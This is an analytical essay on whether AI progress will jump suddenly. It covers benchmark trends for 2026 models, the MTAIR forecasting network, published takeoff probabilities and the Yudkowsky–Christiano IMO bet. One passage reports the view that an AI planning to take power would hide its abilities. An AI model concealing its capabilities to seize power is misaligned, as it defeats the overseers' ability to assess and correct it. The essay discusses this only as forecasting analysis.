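Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra around the beginning of September. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. This one took about two, so the jump put Claude Fable 5.2 about two months ahead of that rate.

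The jump is larger when Fable 5.2 is compared with Epoch AI's trend line instead of the previous record, because Astra, which held that record, was also above the line. The line predicted about 168 for early November, which puts Fable 5.2 five months ahead of the trend. That is only just within the range of ordinary variation, since Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that week ran from about 164 to 174. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved them by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but "just one data point".

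The other measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for two models from September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

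The best score had risen by 18.5 percentage points in about 11 months. Fable 5.2 added another 20.3 points, a year's progress at that rate. But people who study tests often use the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose about tenfold in those 11 months, and Fable 5.2 raised them only another 2.6-fold. If steady progress means multiplying the odds by the same factor each month, Fable 5.2's gain was equal to less than five months of progress.

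| Measure | Earlier progress | Fable 5.2's gain | Gain in months of earlier progress | Jump, after subtracting two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 14 points a year | 5 points | 4 | 2 months |
| Remote Labor Index, percentage points | 18.5 points in 11 months | 20.3 points | 12 | 10 months |
| Remote Labor Index, odds of success | 10.4-fold in 11 months | 2.6-fold | 5 | 3 months |

If a few projects are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between, a steadily improving agent's percentage score will rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end. The odds correct for much of this, so they are better for judging whether AI research has sped up. The trend in the odds predicted a score of about 29% by November. Freelancers and clients care more about the percentage, because it is the share of projects an agent can take over, and that share almost doubled in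 two months.

Both calculations are uncertain. The earlier trend consists of two scores, the minimum AI Impacts accepts. Mazeika and colleagues reported the first score and Anthropic published the later ones, so differences in how they ran the agents may explain some of the gain. Fable 5.2 got its score at a high-effort setting, which lets the model use more computation on each project.

Other results for the same model can't be converted into years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a test in which teams used the model on biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The comparison covers only two models, so there is no earlier rate of progress to measure the gain against. Mowshowitz considers the results a modest improvement.

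### How quickly does AI cross the human range?

If AI takes a long time to pass through the range of human ability, that is evidence against a jump at the human level. Chess programs could play a complete game at about a beginner's level by the late 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, about 40 years later, in 1997. Go programs played like weak amateurs in the 1980s, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Progress through the human range took decades in both games, as Christiano's view would suggest, though much of that time was spent waiting for faster computers.

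More recent crossings look much shorter. On the Remote Labor Index, agents would go from matching professionals on 10% of projects to 90% in about 21 months if their odds of success kept growing as they did before Fable 5.2. This assumes that agents will progress as steadily on the hardest projects as on the easier ones, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

METR's measure gives a somewhat longer crossing for software. *The Customer Is the Builder* counts 8 hours as a skilled person's workday and 2,000 hours as a work year. Going from one to the other is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings, which would take a little under three years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower one. At either rate, AI could move from day-long tasks to year-long ones through steady progress, without a jump.

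High scores also don't mean that AI has crossed the human range in an actual job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Unreleased models and help from AI

All of these trends date models by when the public learned of them, which can create a jump or hide one. Suppose a company improves its models steadily but always waits six months to release them. If it then releases its newest model immediately, the public sees six months of extra progress at once, although the company's pace has not changed. Withholding a model can also hide a jump. Epoch AI's table shows no break that spring, but it has no entry for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not release it to the public. The next record in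 the table is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released later in April, which scored 161.7 when the trend predicted about 160. Claude Fable 5 then set a record of 162.5 in June, when the trend predicted 162.

The latest data also reflect AI's help with research. Anthropic's score on the ECI rose 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, about twice as fast as the trend of 14 points a year. If AI's help accounts for 80% of that acceleration, as METR guesses for Anthropic's recent progress, people alone would have raised the score by about 7 points, to between 169 and 170, only about six weeks ahead of the trend.

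That estimate suggests that most of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend came from feedback, but it depends on METR's guess and on two scores that are each uncertain by about three points. The reasoning models of 2024 remain the clearest recent example of a break that people produced without much help from AI.

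## How likely is a jump, and how are the estimates made?

Forecasters estimating the probability of a jump have to combine very different kinds of evidence, including the record of past technologies, human evolution, the hardware overhang and the possibility of a missing component. Published estimates for a jump or a fast takeoff range from about 2% to 85%, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because many of them were estimating different events.

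### MTAIR's network of questions

MTAIR links the considerations in a network, where the answer to one question changes the probabilities of the answers to others. In the part of the network that *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes, the first question is what type of HLMI will be developed, such as an extension of today's deep learning or a whole brain emulation. The next is whether hardware or software will be the last requirement to be met.

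- If hardware comes last, there is a jump to HLMI only if a system with slightly too little computing power would be much less capable.
- If software comes last, there is a jump if the final step supplies a missing component. If it doesn't, there is a jump only if few breakthroughs remain.
- Capability could also jump from HLMI to something far beyond it, if the first HLMI overshoots the human level or can suddenly use a large hardware overhang.

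MTAIR's estimate of the number of remaining breakthroughs is higher if intelligence is hard to improve around the human level, and lower if HLMI is close. The arrows in MTAIR's network represent evidence, not necessarily causation, so the date of HLMI can affect the estimate even though it can't cause the number of breakthroughs.

MTAIR describes this structure without giving a probability for a jump. Some made-up numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware comes last, and a 10% chance of a jump if it does. If software comes last, suppose there is a 10% chance that the final step is a missing component, and otherwise a 20% chance that few breakthroughs remain. The chance of a jump to HLMI is then

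0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 19%.

A 5% chance of a jump from HLMI to something far beyond it would raise the total to 23% if the two jumps were independent. But they are probably correlated, because both are more likely if intelligence is easy to improve around the human level, so the total would be closer to 19%.

### How much should an analogy count?

MTAIR uses evidence from human evolution, the human brain, human culture, machine learning and the history of AI to estimate how hard it is to improve intelligence. It combines this evidence using a naive Bayes classifier, which starts from an initial probability, called the prior, and adjusts it for each piece of evidence.

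The method assesses confidence in a claim separately from the claim's relevance to AI. For example, biologists may be able to establish whether intelligence rose rapidly during human evolution, but how far that finding applies to machines is much less certain, and biologists have no special expertise on that question.

A likelihood ratio expresses relevance. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The calculation uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

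new odds = prior odds × the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

MTAIR applies this method to the difficulty of improving intelligence, but the arithmetic is the same for the probability of a jump. For example, if the prior is 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and three pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 0.7, the new odds are 1/19 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11, a probability of about 10%.

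Evidence moves the estimate less when it is uncertain. Suppose some claim about evolution has a 60% chance of being true if a jump is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Starting from 5%, the probability of a jump rises to 9.5% if the claim is true and falls to 2.9% if it is false. Someone who is 80% sure of the claim should take the weighted average of these two figures, 8.2%. If the claim were equally likely with or without a jump, even complete certainty about it would leave the estimate at 5%.

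The method is "naive" because it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. But many arguments about AI overlap. For example, MTAIR lists both the small size of the human genome and the uniformity of the cortex as possible signs that intelligence is easy to improve. A simple brain design would explain both, so someone who already knows one learns less from the other. In the illustration, the result rises from 10% to 18% if the evidence with a ratio of 2 is counted twice, and to 31% if it is counted three times.

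The choice of prior matters just as much. AI Impacts' data on past technologies suggest a prior of about 2% or 14%, depending on the question. The same three pieces of evidence raise these to 4% and 25%.

Evidence from today's machine learning is especially hard to weigh because people may expect a jump whether or not they think researchers have already found the key insight. Those who think it has been found expect current methods to keep improving easily as they are scaled up, while those who think it is still missing expect these methods to stall. Neither rapid progress nor a stall is therefore clear evidence against a jump.

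### Four views

MTAIR uses the network's outputs to summarize the public positions of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hanson, along with a skeptical view:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around HLMI without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| World economy after HLMI | Growth accelerates, with no significant doublings on the way | Growth accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Takes years or longer to double |
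| Many comparably powerful HLMI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky is the only one of the four who expects a jump. Christiano agrees with him that feedback will eventually make growth explosive, so much of their disagreement is about the period before that. The yes-or-no answers also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Christiano, for example, still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

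### What the published probabilities refer to

Davidson's estimate is the published one that best matches a jump without self-improvement. In 2023 he tentatively put the probability of a jump around the human range of ability at about 6%, where a jump means more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once. He found the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing but didn't want to rule jumps out.

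Davidson's forecast for takeoff as a whole includes feedback. He gives a 20% chance that AI will go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them in under about ten months. This includes about ten percentage points that he added to his model's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a jump. That adjustment is larger than 6 points, perhaps because a smaller jump would be enough. In his simple calculation, the entire gap equals about eight years of human progress.

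In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own doubling rule, at about 30%. He put 10% to 20% on the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky describes. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for a hard takeoff depended on the definition. He gave 70% using an intuitive definition and about 85% using Christiano's rule.

Yudkowsky endorsed a colleague's summary, which put the chance of a slow takeoff by Christiano's rule at far below 30%. According to the summary, a slow takeoff requires AI that can double world output to arrive before superintelligence and not lead to it within four years. Companies must also use that AI, and regulators must let them. Any of these conditions could fail without a jump in the technology.

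| Source | Event | Probability | Includes feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' data | A given measure makes a robust jump of at least 100 years within 20 years | About 2% | No |
| AI Impacts' data | A jump of that size carries AI past the human level | About 14% | No |
| Davidson | AI jumps by more than ten years around the human range | About 6% | No |
| Davidson | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under 0.8 years | 20% | Yes |
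| Christiano | Output doubles in one year before it doubles over four | About 30% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Output doubles in one year before it doubles over four | About 85% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Hard takeoff, intuitively defined | 70% | Yes |

Christiano's 30% and Kokotajlo's 85% refer to the same event, so the two forecasters disagree. Neither figure can be compared with Davidson's 6%, because a fast takeoff and a jump are different events. By Christiano's rule, takeoff can be fast without any jump if AI's output grows quickly enough from a small base. Takeoff would also still count as slow if a jump came after a four-year doubling.

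The ten-year jump Davidson considers also spans more effective compute as AI progress speeds up. At the recent rate of about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, it would span about 11 orders of magnitude, more than the largest effective compute gap he considered plausible. Someone who agreed with his reasoning in 2023 could therefore give the jump a lower probability now.

### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about both how to forecast and what to expect. Christiano starts from the usual pattern in technology, that progress is mostly gradual when many people are working on something valuable. He thinks a new approach usually begins worse than the old one, and that in important fields people start investing in it well before it overtakes the old one. Forecasters can then track the progress of both approaches as continuous curves and estimate when they will cross.

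One objection is that this rule depends on what counts as a field. AI is crowded, but only a handful of people may be working on the method that eventually leads to HLMI. If that method caused a jump, someone could defend the rule afterwards by saying the jump came from an uncrowded field. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If it were a good reason to expect jumps, abrupt progress should be common in those fields too.

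Yudkowsky thinks progress may be abrupt in ways people care about, even if someone later finds a measure on which it looks gradual. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its growth from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society.

Data on world output may not show in time whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky expects output to grow at ordinary rates until AI suddenly kills everyone, partly because an AI planning to take power would hide its abilities. He and Paul Christiano therefore looked for conflicting predictions that could be checked sooner, and the clearest disagreement they found was about AI's performance in mathematics.

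### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. About 8% of them win gold medals. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of the probability that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's estimate was 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. Christiano put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

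Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced Google DeepMind's result in July 2025. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that OpenAI's model also reached the standard and that both models scored 35 of 42 points.

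The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, that person would have given Christiano only about 52% of the weight, because both had expected that outcome. Christiano thought smaller shifts would be reasonable in either case, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

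He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. That condition was met in 2025, when both models failed on the sixth problem.

Even a smaller change may be too much, because the medal depended partly on that year's problems. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), which uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team, the five problems that the models solved are rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth is rated 50. Another Google system, AlphaProof, had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or lower, so the same models might have missed gold in a more typical year. Epoch AI credits the models with unusual reliability, since each had only one chance to submit its answers and made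 no logical errors on the five problems.

The forecast was also a poor test of whether progress is gradual. In 2022 Christiano noted that there was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, and that companies had invested little in it. His argument for smooth progress applies to crowded fields, so it supported few predictions about theorem proving.

AI's yearly results at the International Mathematical Olympiad look more like fast progress than a single leap. Google's systems solved four problems in 2024, taking up to three days on some, and its model solved five in 2025 within the contest's time limits. Chen reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get a perfect score. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a system from Huawei also got full marks. These counts are only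 a rough guide, because the problems vary in difficulty.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano had already written, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been fast, near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought that a gold medal would most likely come from a more traditional theorem prover, and that language models were very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. He was wrong about the kind of system, but the problem that the language models failed to solve in 2025 was a hard one in combinatorics.

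The perfect scores of 2026 fall outside the forecast period. They also come from the same run of progress as the 2025 medals, so treating them as separate evidence for Yudkowsky's outlook risks counting much of the same evidence twice.
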